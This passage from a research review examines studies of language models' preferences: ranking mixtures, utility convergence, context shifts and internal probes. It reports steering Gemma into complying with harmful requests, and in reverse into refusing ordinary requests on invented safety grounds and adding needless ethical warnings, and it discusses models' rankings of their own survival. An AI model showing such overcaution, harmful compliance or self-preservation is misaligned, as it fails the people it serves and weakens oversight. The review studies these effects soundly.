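The number of rankings shows no clear trend with model size. Its rank correlation with parameter count is 0.16 for moral dilemmas, 0.24 for half-lives, −0.22 for jokes and −0.49 for city populations. With seven models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant. Size is also a poor measure of capability in this group, since the models come from several generations and Qwen 3.6 35B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

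Comparisons within a model family are also inconclusive. Gemma 4 31B has fewer moral rankings than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B, but about three times as many rankings for jokes. Qwen 3.6 35B has fewer rankings than Qwen 2.5 14B on three lists and about the same number on the fourth. The Qwen result is consistent with the number of rankings falling as capability rises, but it comes from a single pair of models that also differ in age and training.

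DeepSeek-R1 14B is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on a larger model's outputs. It has about as many rankings as Qwen 2.5 14B on every list except the moral dilemmas, where it has about two more. A model's origins may therefore matter at least as much as its ability.

The moral rankings are easiest to interpret for Gemma 4 31B and for people. Gemma 4 31B protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The main human ranking is similar (rank correlation 0.68). The next largest human ranking favors law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. The two rankings found for Gemma 3 12B match neither pattern. One ranks pregnant women high but a child in a pushchair low.

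The human figure comes from the pooled answers of many people, so it mainly reflects differences between them. Any one person might have a single ranking, so the figure isn't a fair benchmark for a single model.

### Whether the extra rankings are real

The mixture model often predicted choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues held out every answer for a fifth of the pairs, fitted both models to the rest, and repeated this until they had held out each pair once. The mixture did as well or better in most cases, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more parameters.

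Extra rankings improved predictions most for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and city populations. The researchers' explanation is that the answers on those last two lists are close to a single ranking, but their counts don't support this. Five of the seven models have an effective number above 1.6 on jokes, and OLMo 3 7B has one of 4.86 on city populations. If extra rankings don't improve predictions, there is little reason to believe that the model uses them, which weakens the finding of 3.12 rankings for Gemma 4 31B on jokes.

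More seriously, the mixture doesn't account for all the violations it is meant to explain. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and list, the fit found only one ranking, even though the test for strong stochastic transitivity had rejected a single ranking in all eight. For example, the fit found one moral ranking for Gemma 4 31B, but the model's shortfall is still about 3 percentage points larger than in the simulations. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, it is almost 8 points larger. Something other than a mixture must be producing these violations, and it could also be affecting the cases where the fit found several rankings.

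Across the seven models, the size of the violations on moral dilemmas is almost unrelated to the number of rankings. GPT-OSS 20B has the smallest violations, with an excess of 2.6 points, but the second-highest number of rankings. OLMo 3 7B has the largest violations and a number of rankings near the middle. Two sharply opposed rankings can cause larger violations than four similar ones, so the number of rankings doesn't measure how inconsistent a model is.

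Correlated noise is one alternative, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model has one ranking, but its inclination to protect children varies from one answer to the next and affects all children equally. It will choose very consistently between two children and much less consistently between a child and an adult. If it picks child 1 over child 2 98 percent of the time and child 2 over an adult 69 percent of the time, it might pick child 1 over the adult only 76 percent of the time. These choices break the condition even though the model has only one ranking. A mixture model could still fit the answers well with two rankings, one that puts children higher and another that puts them lower.

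The instructions may add rankings too. Two of the four prompts asked the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian, and the main analysis pools the answers from all four. A model might have one ranking as a comedian and another as itself. The researchers checked that violations persist within each prompt, but counting the rankings separately for each prompt would show how many the model has under fixed instructions.

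The highest counts are the least certain. When the researchers simulated choices from known rankings, the fitting procedure recovered one, two or three rankings well. With five, it still found the main ranking but recovered the minor ones less accurately. The main text describes recovery as good up to four rankings, but the simulations did not test four. Because the fit allows no more than five, DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 and OLMo 3 7B's 4.86 are close to the maximum. These two models may have more than five rankings, or their choices may follow a pattern that no small set of rankings can describe.

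The results on factual lists make it harder to interpret the counts as evidence about values. Population rankings have one correct answer, but DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, when the city is actually 19th. The researchers call these persistent mistakes about particular items structured confusion, and contrast them with the pluralism they see in moral choices.

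The fit doesn't distinguish confusion from pluralism. The researchers decide by subject, treating several rankings of cities as confusion and several rankings of people as a plurality of values. But a model that gives confused answers about cities may also give confused answers to moral dilemmas. A single ranking is also ambiguous. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking of city populations closely follows the true order, whereas the researchers suspect that the models with one ranking for half-lives have learned too little about them to have more.

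If a model that writes out its reasoning really uses a ranking that protects high-status people, that reasoning should mention status more often in the answers that fit the ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest testing this and searching for the rankings in the models' internal activity, but leave both to future work.

### Agreement between models

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities of every pair of models in their study and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They call this utility convergence and suggest that it comes from overlapping pretraining data.

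Later training could have the same effect. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests applied to language models, reports that larger and more heavily aligned models generally score higher on socially desirable values. It also cites evidence that standard alignment training reduces the variety of values in a model's outputs.

Some of the convergence may come from better measurement. Noise in either model's utilities lowers the correlation between them:

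observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a model's measured utilities that would reappear in a repeat measurement. If two models' utilities have a true correlation of 0.9 and each model's reliability is 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.45. With reliabilities of 0.95, it is about 0.86. Weaker models make noisier choices, so measured agreement between models would rise with capability even if their underlying preferences were equally similar at every capability level.

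Wang and colleagues also found agreement in revealed preferences, but the amount depended on the kind of task and how finely they divided it. The table shows the median rank correlation across all pairs of their 20 models.

| What the models ranked | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Categories of question | 0.79 |
| Individual questions | 0.63 |
| Sectors of the economy | 0.53 |
| Individual occupational tasks | 0.46 |

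Each category or sector score averages over 20 items, which removes some of the noise and probably explains part of the higher correlations. Noise doesn't explain why weak models ranked occupational tasks more like other weak models than like strong ones, because noisier versions of the same preferences should agree least with one another.

Agreement between models does not show how many rankings each one has. If two models both used one ranking 70 percent of the time and its reverse 30 percent of the time, they would agree perfectly, yet each would have an effective number of 1.84, and two models with a single ranking each could disagree about everything.

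In the moral dilemmas that Chawla and colleagues studied, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings, but some of the separate rankings behind them conflict. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B differ overall but share some of their separate rankings.

### Closeness to human moral choices

The largest study of scale and moral choice also uses the Moral Machine. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations ranging from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using estimated sizes for closed models. Each configuration judged 10,000 crash scenarios, or 5,000 if it used extended reasoning.

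The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, species, social status and the number of people at risk. Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed the probability of a choice. If a model spares a young person 20 percentage points more often than an elderly one, other things being equal, its score for age is 0.20. The distance between a model's nine scores and the human average measures how far its moral choices are from people's.

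This distance shrank as models grew:

distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance by about 21 percent, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Size explained half of the variation between configurations on this scale. Once Takemoto accounted for size, release date explained no more of the variation, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a change over time would be hard to detect.

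Reasoning also brought models closer to people, especially small models. Takemoto's estimates imply that it reduces the distance by about 30 percent at 1 billion parameters and 9 percent at 100 billion.

Larger models also differed less from one another in their distance from people. Takemoto suggests that they may be converging on a shared moral outlook, or that each may be answering more consistently. Greater consistency could also explain part of the main trend. A model that answered at random would score zero on every factor, so it could move closer to people just by responding to the factors people care about.

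Neither explanation implies fewer rankings per model. The human average combines the rankings of people who disagree, and a model could match it exactly by mixing those rankings in the right proportions. A model that always followed the most common human ranking would have only one ranking but might be further from the average. A model's distance from the average can therefore shrink while its number of rankings rises, falls or stays the same.

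### Counting values with factor analysis

Psychologists count values and personality traits with factor analysis, which reduces many correlated answers to a small number of dimensions. If people who value tradition also tend to value obedience and security, one factor might account for all three. Several groups have applied this method, or the closely related principal component analysis, to language models.

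*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. The researchers measured 33 models, each under 21 prompts that pushed it towards particular values, and analysed all 693 combinations together. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also found five factors, from answers to 240 questionnaire items. These five factors appeared again when the researchers averaged each model's 15 runs, so they reflect differences between models.

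*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single dimension accounts for 47.1 percent of the variation among 50 models on 45 questionnaires, and five dimensions account for 74.0 percent. The main dimension partly reflects how readily a model agrees with statements about inner experience and partly how socially desirable its answers are, rather than a particular value.

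These counts describe how models differ from one another, not how many values each one has. If 50 models all had the same ten values to the same degree, their answers wouldn't vary and the analysis would find no factors. Splitting the models by size wouldn't solve the problem, because finding fewer factors among large models could mean either that each has fewer values or that they resemble one another more.

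*Value Portrait* (2025) addresses the question more directly by comparing profiles of ten basic values within model families. Larger models scored some values clearly higher than others, whereas smaller ones gave all ten similar scores. Larger models may distinguish more values, but it is equally possible that smaller models respond less to an item's content, which would even out their scores just as noise lowers preference strength.

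*Beyond Confidence* (2026) analyses models' assessments of their own performance one model at a time, which avoids confusing differences between models with differences within one. The ratings cover seven aspects of competence and feeling. Most models' ratings separated roughly along those lines, but those of several smaller open models collapsed into one factor. GPT-OSS 20B's ratings did too, so size alone doesn't explain this. Nobody has yet shown the same pattern for models' preferences.

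Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, counted dimensions inside the models instead. The study used linear probes to find a direction for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The six directions spanned five dimensions at both sizes. However, the method first subtracts the average of the six directions, which limits the count to five, so it couldn't have detected an increase in the larger model. Also, the probes detect whether a sentence involves a moral concern, which a model can represent without preferring anything.

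The most direct evidence on how many rankings a model has comes from asking it for a complete ranking several times. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each rank 140 moral statements by priority, ten times at each of two temperatures. Each answer is a complete ranking, so a model that switched between rankings should give visibly different lists. Pairwise choices can't reveal such switching, because each one may come from a different ranking.

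Some models, including Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, produced almost the same list every time. In some cases the lists varied so little that the researchers couldn't extract the three dimensions they needed to compare the models with people. This counts against the idea that every model switches between several rankings, and the two Qwen models show that a model doesn't have to be large to be this stable. The evidence is limited, though, because rewording the prompt changed the results noticeably, and a model that writes out 140 items in one go may keep to a familiar order that it wouldn't follow when choosing between two of them.

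## How far preferences shift with the task around the question

A model whose choices come from several rankings may switch between them at random, as Chawla and colleagues assume, or use different rankings for different tasks. Trhlik and colleagues tested the second possibility in June 2026, using more than 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

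Besides a neutral question, the researchers used four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. They set the task in one line before the options, and in another line after them told the model to write the piece and say which option it preferred. The model could write up to 768 tokens before its final answer. They didn't tell the model to play a character in any of these tasks.

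The choice is also part of the task, unlike in Mazeika and colleagues' test with an unrelated software log.

### Countries and outcomes in five contexts

The first experiment asked models to compare 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, and two were factual (which is more democratic, and which has the higher life expectancy). In every context, the researchers asked each question 40 times about each of the 105 pairs of countries, 20 times in each order. They then tested whether a model's answers differed between each pair of contexts. The answers differed in 37 percent of 300 tests, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. The share was 40 percent for matters of taste and 31 percent for the factual questions.

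Relative to their own averages, all five models leaned towards the Global South in vlog scripts and towards the Global North under the neutral question. On questions of taste, Llama 70B ranked northern countries an average of 2.7 places higher than southern ones under the neutral question, compared with 0.7 places in vlog scripts. The neutral question is therefore another context that slants the answers.

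The second experiment used 50 outcomes from the original *Utility Engineering* study, covering human life, money, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs 20 times in every context, and the researchers fitted a separate Thurstone model for each context. The rankings stayed very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but an average of 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

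Both results can be true because the correlation mostly reflects large differences, such as that between a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a nuclear war. Many other outcomes are close in value. Fourteen of the 50 are a single death averted or a single healthy year of life added in one of seven world regions, so a small change in utility can move them several places in the ranking.

Some of these changes could still matter. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death, and did so for six of the seven regions. It did the same for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

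Trhlik and colleagues argue that the instability is greatest in human life and self-preservation, the areas that matter most for safety. The evidence for self-preservation is weak, because it covers only four outcomes and three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every context. Outcomes about animals moved more, by 3.1 places on average.

### Comparison with rewording and temperature

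To find out how much rankings change for incidental reasons, the researchers repeated the country experiment on Llama 70B with a few words changed (such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one) and at five lower temperatures. Rewording made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests (10 percent). Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5 percent), about what chance would produce. For the same model, changing the context made a difference in 22 of 60 tests (37 percent).

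Rewording also produced smaller shifts, moving a country by an average of 0.36 places out of 15, while a change of context moved it by 1.03 places on the questions of taste. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the rewording average includes the factual questions, on which rankings hardly move.

This is good evidence that context affects Llama 70B's answers about countries. The researchers did not run the same checks on the other four models or on the 50 outcomes, so it is unclear how much of the movement in those results is noise.

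### Whether more capable models shift more

Trhlik and colleagues write that sensitivity to context "appears to track capability", because Llama 8B changed least and Claude most. The table shows four of their measures. The second column counts the tests in which a model's answers about countries differed between two contexts. For the 50 outcomes, the next two columns show the share of rank changes that were significant and the average change in rank. The last column shows how many times larger a typical exchange rate (the ratio of two outcomes' utilities) was at its highest across contexts than at its lowest.

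| Model | Country tests with a difference | Significant rank changes | Average rank change | Median exchange-rate variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 60 | 12.0% | 2.7 places | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 | 17.4% | 1.5 places | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 of 60 | 29.4% | 3.0 places | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 17.6% | 2.9 places | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33.0% | 2.6 places | 3.68 |

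Claude had almost three times as many significant rank changes as Llama 8B, but its outcomes moved about as far. This is most likely because a shift of a given size is easier to detect when a model's answers vary less between attempts. The pattern is clearest in the two Llama models, where the larger one had more significant changes even though its outcomes moved only about half as far.

Another experiment on Llama 70B supports this explanation. When the researchers made it answer the country questions without writing anything first, its answers became more consistent, and the number of tests with a significant difference rose from 22 to 41 out of 60. Yet the shift towards the Global South between the neutral question and the vlog script fell from 2.0 places to 1.0. The researchers say that greater consistency made the shifts easier to detect. The number of significant results is therefore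 a poor measure of how far preferences move.

The average rank change has the opposite problem, because it includes random movement. If much of Llama 8B's 2.7 places is noise and little of Claude's 2.6 is, then Claude's preferences depend more on context than Llama 8B's do. The published averages can't show whether this is the case. To estimate how much noise to subtract, researchers could split each model's 20 answers per pair into two halves and measure how far the rankings differ between halves within one context.

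Other details weaken the trend. Qwen3 30B had far more significant rank changes than Llama 70B, so size doesn't explain the order of the models. Claude's 11 money outcomes moved 4.0 places on average, which raised its overall average considerably. Without them, its average is about 2.2 places, compared with 3.0 for Llama 8B.

Claude's lead on countries comes from the factual questions. Its answers differed between contexts in 14 of 20 tests on democracy and life expectancy, while no other model's answers differed in more than 6. On questions of taste, Claude's answers differed about as often as Qwen's (19 and 20 of 40 tests). Because the effect is strongest on factual questions, it is weak evidence that Claude's preferences depend more on context than other models' do.

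### Why exchange rates vary so much

The last column of the table is the best evidence for a trend, since it measures the size of a change and rises from 1.69 in Llama 8B to 3.68 in Claude. The median across all five models is 2.47. To calculate an exchange rate, the researchers set the utility of "no change from the current state" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's:

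exchange rate = |μ(A) / μ(B)|

These ratios are unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Suppose averting a death has a utility of 3, and receiving $1 has a utility of 0.1 in one context and 0.3 in another. The exchange rate drops from 30 to 10, although the utility of the dollar rose by only 0.2. If the utility of averting a death rose by 0.2 instead, the rate would only go from 30 to 32.

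In Mistral, one exchange rate in 20 varied by a factor of more than 155. The list includes receiving or owing $1, which a model is likely to rate about the same as no change. Items like these probably account for many of the most extreme cases.

Taking the median reduces the influence of small denominators, but a shift in the zero point affects every ratio. If averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, the exchange rate is 3. If the model then likes the status quo one unit less, both utilities rise by one and the rate falls to 2, even though the model would still make the same choices between averting the death and receiving the money. Trhlik and colleagues noticed a strong dislike of the status quo in Mistral's Reddit posts, which would have altered all of its exchange rates in that context.

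Consistent answers also make distances between utilities harder to measure. A model that picks one outcome over another 99.9 percent of the time and a model that picks it 99.9999 percent of the time will both usually pick it 20 times out of 20, but under the Thurstone formula the gap in utility is about one and a half times as wide for the second model. Comparisons with other outcomes can narrow the estimate, unless no outcomes lie between the two. More capable models could therefore have less certain exchange rates because they choose more consistently.

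Variation also doesn't simply increase with size in the two Llama models. The median is higher for the 70B model, but a quarter of the 8B model's exchange rates varied by a factor of at least 5.4, compared with 3.1 for the 70B model.

When the researchers used $1 million or $100 million as the denominator, which should be well away from zero, the rate for human life still varied by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. So the instability is real, but smaller than the headline figure. Figures for each model would test the trend better, but the researchers did not publish them. Removing written reasoning reduced the median variation in Qwen from 2.33 to 1.36.

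### What a shift between contexts could mean

One possibility is that the model's values themselves change. Trhlik and colleagues lean towards this view. They suggest that the model learned different systems of judgement from sources such as Reddit and news sites, whose writers had different values, and that different contexts activate different systems.

But the same values could also lead a model to make different choices in different situations. People choose one restaurant for a date and another for a business lunch without changing their taste in food. In Reddit posts, Claude gave higher ranks to owing money and even to a crash in the housing market. Its preference against debt may be weaker in that context, or debt may make a better story for a post.

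The model may also be inferring what the user wants. Someone who asks for a vlog script probably hopes for something livelier than a school essay, and a more capable model should infer this better. It would then shift more between contexts even if its preferences were otherwise the same.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers about the user. They say their main claim holds either way, which is true for someone auditing a model's behaviour. The distinction matters more for whether preferences become entangled with context, because a model with one fixed set of values and a good sense of its audience would produce the same results as a model whose values change.

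The factual questions provide a partial check. The model's answers about which country has the higher life expectancy also shifted with context. A change in values can't explain that, so the shifts must have another cause, which may also affect answers on matters of taste. But the effect on facts was small, with the gap between northern and southern countries varying across contexts by 0.4 places on the factual questions and by 1.9 on questions of taste. A more direct test would be to ask the model, in each context, which option the user would prefer. If those predictions shifted along with its own choices, the third explanation would become more likely.

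### General principles and concrete cases

An earlier study interprets differences of this kind as inconsistency. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and followed each question with concrete cases. They measured the deviation as

D = | P(principle, in the cases) − P(principle, in general) |

If a model always endorses a principle in general but follows it in only six out of ten cases, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

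Several of Gu and colleagues' examples don't involve a contradiction. In one case, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five, but refused to swerve into two people to spare five. The paper counts the refusal as a deviation, but the model had only endorsed sacrificing one. A single rule that weighs lives saved against people harmed could produce all three answers.

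In another case, GPT-4.1's first answer was that people generally put looks before money when choosing a partner. Playing "Peter", it picked the more attractive woman, and playing "Kate", it picked the richer man. Kate's choice doesn't break a principle the model had stated, because the first answer only described what people generally do. The difference between Peter's and Kate's choices is more revealing, because only the names and genders changed. When asked to justify Kate's choice, the model gave compatibility as the reason and did not mention gender.

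The clearest sign of inconsistency comes from a question about bonuses. When the prompt described a colleague who contributed 5 percent less than others but insisted on equal bonuses, the model's answer was that the colleague wanted more money. When the prompt put the model in the colleague's place, the answer was instead that performance is hard to measure.

Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the comparison because it stayed neutral on about 84 percent of the general questions, although it did choose in the concrete cases. A model can have preferences about cases without endorsing any general principle behind them, and a test that starts from principles will miss those preferences. The study doesn't compare models of different sizes, so it provides no evidence of a trend with capability.

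### Details that matter morally

Some changes of context ought to affect a decision. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses 302 dilemmas in which a person can break a moral rule to prevent some harm. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. The first spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes by the gang. The second describes the victims' suffering, and the third makes the victims the reader's family or friends.

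Twenty-two models with reasoning turned off gave 60 answers to each version. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favoured following the rules in the original dilemmas moved about as much as the others.

People moved in the same direction. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the share who would break the rule rose by 8 points when the benefits were explicit, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 12 when the victims were close to them. Explicit benefits, by contrast, had the largest effect on most models.

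The study breaks down its results for the 15 open-weight models by size. The table's third column shows how often a model was close to evenly split on the original dilemma, meaning it broke the rule in 40 to 60 percent of its answers. The last three columns show the average shift towards breaking the rule, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Models | Close to evenly split | Explicit benefits | Vivid suffering | Family or friends |
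|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 11 | 17.0% | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 2 | 5.6% | 12.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Over 100 billion | 2 | 6.5% | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.7 |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that sensitivity to all three variations increases with scale. The increase is negligible for explicit benefits, at about one point, but the shift for family and friends more than triples.

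The larger models seem to give more weight to particular features of the situation, especially personal relationships. Steadier answers can inflate a count of significant changes, but they can't produce this result in the same way because the table shows the size of each shift. Noise could still make shifts in small models look smaller. If a model answered a third of the questions at random, a true shift of 12 points would appear as 8. But random answers would shrink all three columns in the same proportion, and the small models react to explicit benefits almost as much as the large ones do.

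The sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion. Both models in the last row are versions of DeepSeek-V3, and the first row includes much older models such as Llama 2 7B. The table omits the seven closed models, whose sizes are unknown. Their average shifts were 9.1, 7.7 and 6.3 points, all smaller than those of the two larger groups. In open-weight families, newer models tended to be more sensitive than older ones, but among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, newer ones tended to be less sensitive.

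A shift in these dilemmas isn't a sign of unstable values either. Someone who would smuggle medicine for their own child but not for a stranger may have stable values that include loyalty to family. Sauter and Schirmer note that they did not test morally irrelevant changes. Testing them would show how much of the shift is a response to the moral content.

### The same dispute told in different ways

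*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) also uses that kind of test, with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models gave a verdict on each post: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information.

The researchers then changed how the post told the story while keeping the conflict the same. The table shows how often each change altered the verdict. As a baseline, the second column shows how often a model's verdict varied across three runs on the original post.

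| Model | Original post, three runs | Trivial edits | Retold without the forum's style | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

Trivial edits, such as changing the location, had little effect on verdicts, but retelling the story had a much larger one. The figures suggest that the forum's style mattered more than the narrator's perspective, though van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the effect to perspective. The original posts were already in the first person, yet a new first-person version that dropped the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?" changed 21.3 percent of verdicts. A third-person version changed 27.3 percent, only 6 points more.

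The models also gave more verdicts of shared blame or no blame when the stories were retold. This resembles the effect of a Reddit post or a school essay on preferences between countries. The models may have learned how people on the forum assign blame and applied those standards only when the text looked like a forum post. That would fit any of the three explanations.

The last two columns concern the instructions. In one version the model explained itself before giving a verdict, and in the other the same instructions appeared in the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. The researchers conclude that such choices matter more than anything in the story. However, those two columns come from only 100 posts per model, chosen so that the four main verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were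 by far the most stable. Verdicts on the selected posts were therefore easier to change, which exaggerates the effect of the instructions compared with that of the story.

All four models are large, so the study can't show a trend with size. Within each model, a change in presentation was more likely to flip the verdict on posts where the verdict already varied from run to run (correlations of 0.23 to 0.49). Counting flipped verdicts will therefore tend to make a steadier model look less sensitive to context. Counting statistically significant shifts, as the deployment-context study does, will tend to have the opposite effect.

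A model can be consistent under some changes but not others. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models on repeated questions and the least affected by retelling, but moving the instructions changed 39 percent of its verdicts, the highest rate of the four. Four extended-reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. QwQ-32B was the least stable of these, at 22.9 percent.

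## How preferences are represented inside models, and what steering changes

A model may rank countries differently when writing a vlog script than when writing a school essay. Its choices alone can't show whether it has different values in the two tasks or applies the same values differently, so researchers examine and try altering the model's internal activity.

A model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, 5,376 of them in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Linear probes read these lists, and steering changes them by adding a multiple of some direction v to the list h:

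new h = h + c · v

A positive c pushes the activity along the direction and a negative c pushes it the opposite way.

### Better probes in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict each outcome's Thurstone mean and variance from a model's activations. They tested how well these predictions accounted for the model's choices and reported the accuracy at each model's best layer. Accuracy rose with scale, and in the larger models it approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers conclude that the models contain representations of utility.

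The rise in probe accuracy could come from less noise in the larger models' recorded choices. Suppose probes recover the underlying ranking perfectly in a small model and a large one, but noise makes a fifth of the small model's recorded choices, and almost none of the large model's, go against that ranking. The probe would score 80 percent on the small model and nearly 100 percent on the large one. Noisy choices also make the utilities used to train the probe less accurate.

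The narrowing gap between the probe and the direct fit is better evidence, because noise limits the direct fit too. But there were only 500 outcomes, and even small models represent each token with many hundreds of numbers, so an unrestricted probe could match almost any set of 500 utilities. If the test pairs contained outcomes from the probe's training data, the probe could score well even if the model had no representation of utility.

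A stricter test would hold out whole outcomes and also try to predict the small model's utilities from the large model's activity. If the large model's activity predicted them better than the small model's own activity did, the large model's advantage would come from richer descriptions of the outcomes, which help to predict anyone's preferences.

### The preference vector in Gemma and Qwen

Gilg and colleagues dealt with several of these problems in their May 2026 study of Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B:

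1. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set one value against another.
2. They showed the model two tasks at a time, let it choose which to complete, and fitted utilities to its choices.
3. They recorded the model's activity for each task at the boundary between the user's message and the reply.
4. They fitted a probe to 4,000 tasks and used another 1,000 to tune it.
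5. They tested it on the remaining 1,000, with utilities from a separate run.

The predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers trained the probe with one topic at a time left out, such as coding, and tested it on that topic, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen. The probe had therefore learned more than which topics each model prefers.

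The baseline was a second probe, fitted to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. This probe had information about a task's content but not about how Gemma or Qwen processes it. It did worse than the probes fitted to Gemma and Qwen, and the difference was larger on unfamiliar topics.

A more direct test is to change a preference while keeping the task the same. When the researchers added an instruction such as "You adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed in line with the model's choices (correlation 0.95). In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. When they compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions, the task on that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

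The probe still followed the model's choices (0.88) when the prompt gave conflicting instructions, such as to love cheese and find mathematics tedious, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The instructions don't specify how much weight to give each one, so the probe must capture something about how the model weighs them. The earlier results alone could have meant that the probe only detects an instruction to like something.

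### Steering the choice between tasks

Gilg and colleagues then took 150 pairs of tasks, and in each pair added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The largest change they reported was 6 percent of the typical size of the activity in that layer. Gemma chose a task about 1 percent of the time when they subtracted the vector from it and added it to the other task, and about 99 percent of the time when they did the reverse. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering only one of the two tasks changed how often Gemma chose it by about half as much.

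The researchers chose the 6 percent limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory. The swing is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion that the vector can control Gemma's choices.

The vector also affected behaviour beyond task choice. Positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent. Negative steering made it refuse some ordinary requests on invented safety grounds and raise ethical concerns about 49 percent of the harmless business scenarios in one test, up from none. This is direct evidence of a shared representation, since steering with one vector changed task choices, refusals and ethical warnings together.

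Yet Gemma can choose without this direction. When the researchers erased it from the model's activity, 98 to 99 percent of choices stayed the same, whereas erasing a random direction left only 75 to 96 percent unchanged. They suggest that the model spreads the calculation over many directions. Changing this direction can therefore shift Gemma's preferences, but it isn't the only place where Gemma represents them. Several other directions also predicted utilities well on familiar topics, though only the original one worked across topics.

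Another experiment examined how Gemma turns a preference into an answer. The researchers ran a pair of tasks in reverse order and copied the activity at the end of the user's message into a run with the original order. This reversed Gemma's choice in 57 percent of cases. On a smaller set, copying worked 84 percent of the time, and it worked 31 percent of the time when the second run contained two unrelated tasks. So part of what the model represents by the end of the message is which position to pick, regardless of which task is there.

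### One vector for different characters

A model that plays several characters with different tastes could use separate internal machinery for each. Gilg and colleagues tested this with six characters described in Gemma's prompt: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has experiences, and a villain who enjoys cruelty.

When the researchers applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's activity in the villain role, its predictions correlated at 0.24 with the villain's utilities. A probe that only recorded what the assistant likes should have shown a weak negative correlation, because the villain's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. The researchers tested seven characters, including the assistant. Across all 42 combinations of training on one character and testing on another, the probe did better than the similarity of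 the two characters' preferences would predict.

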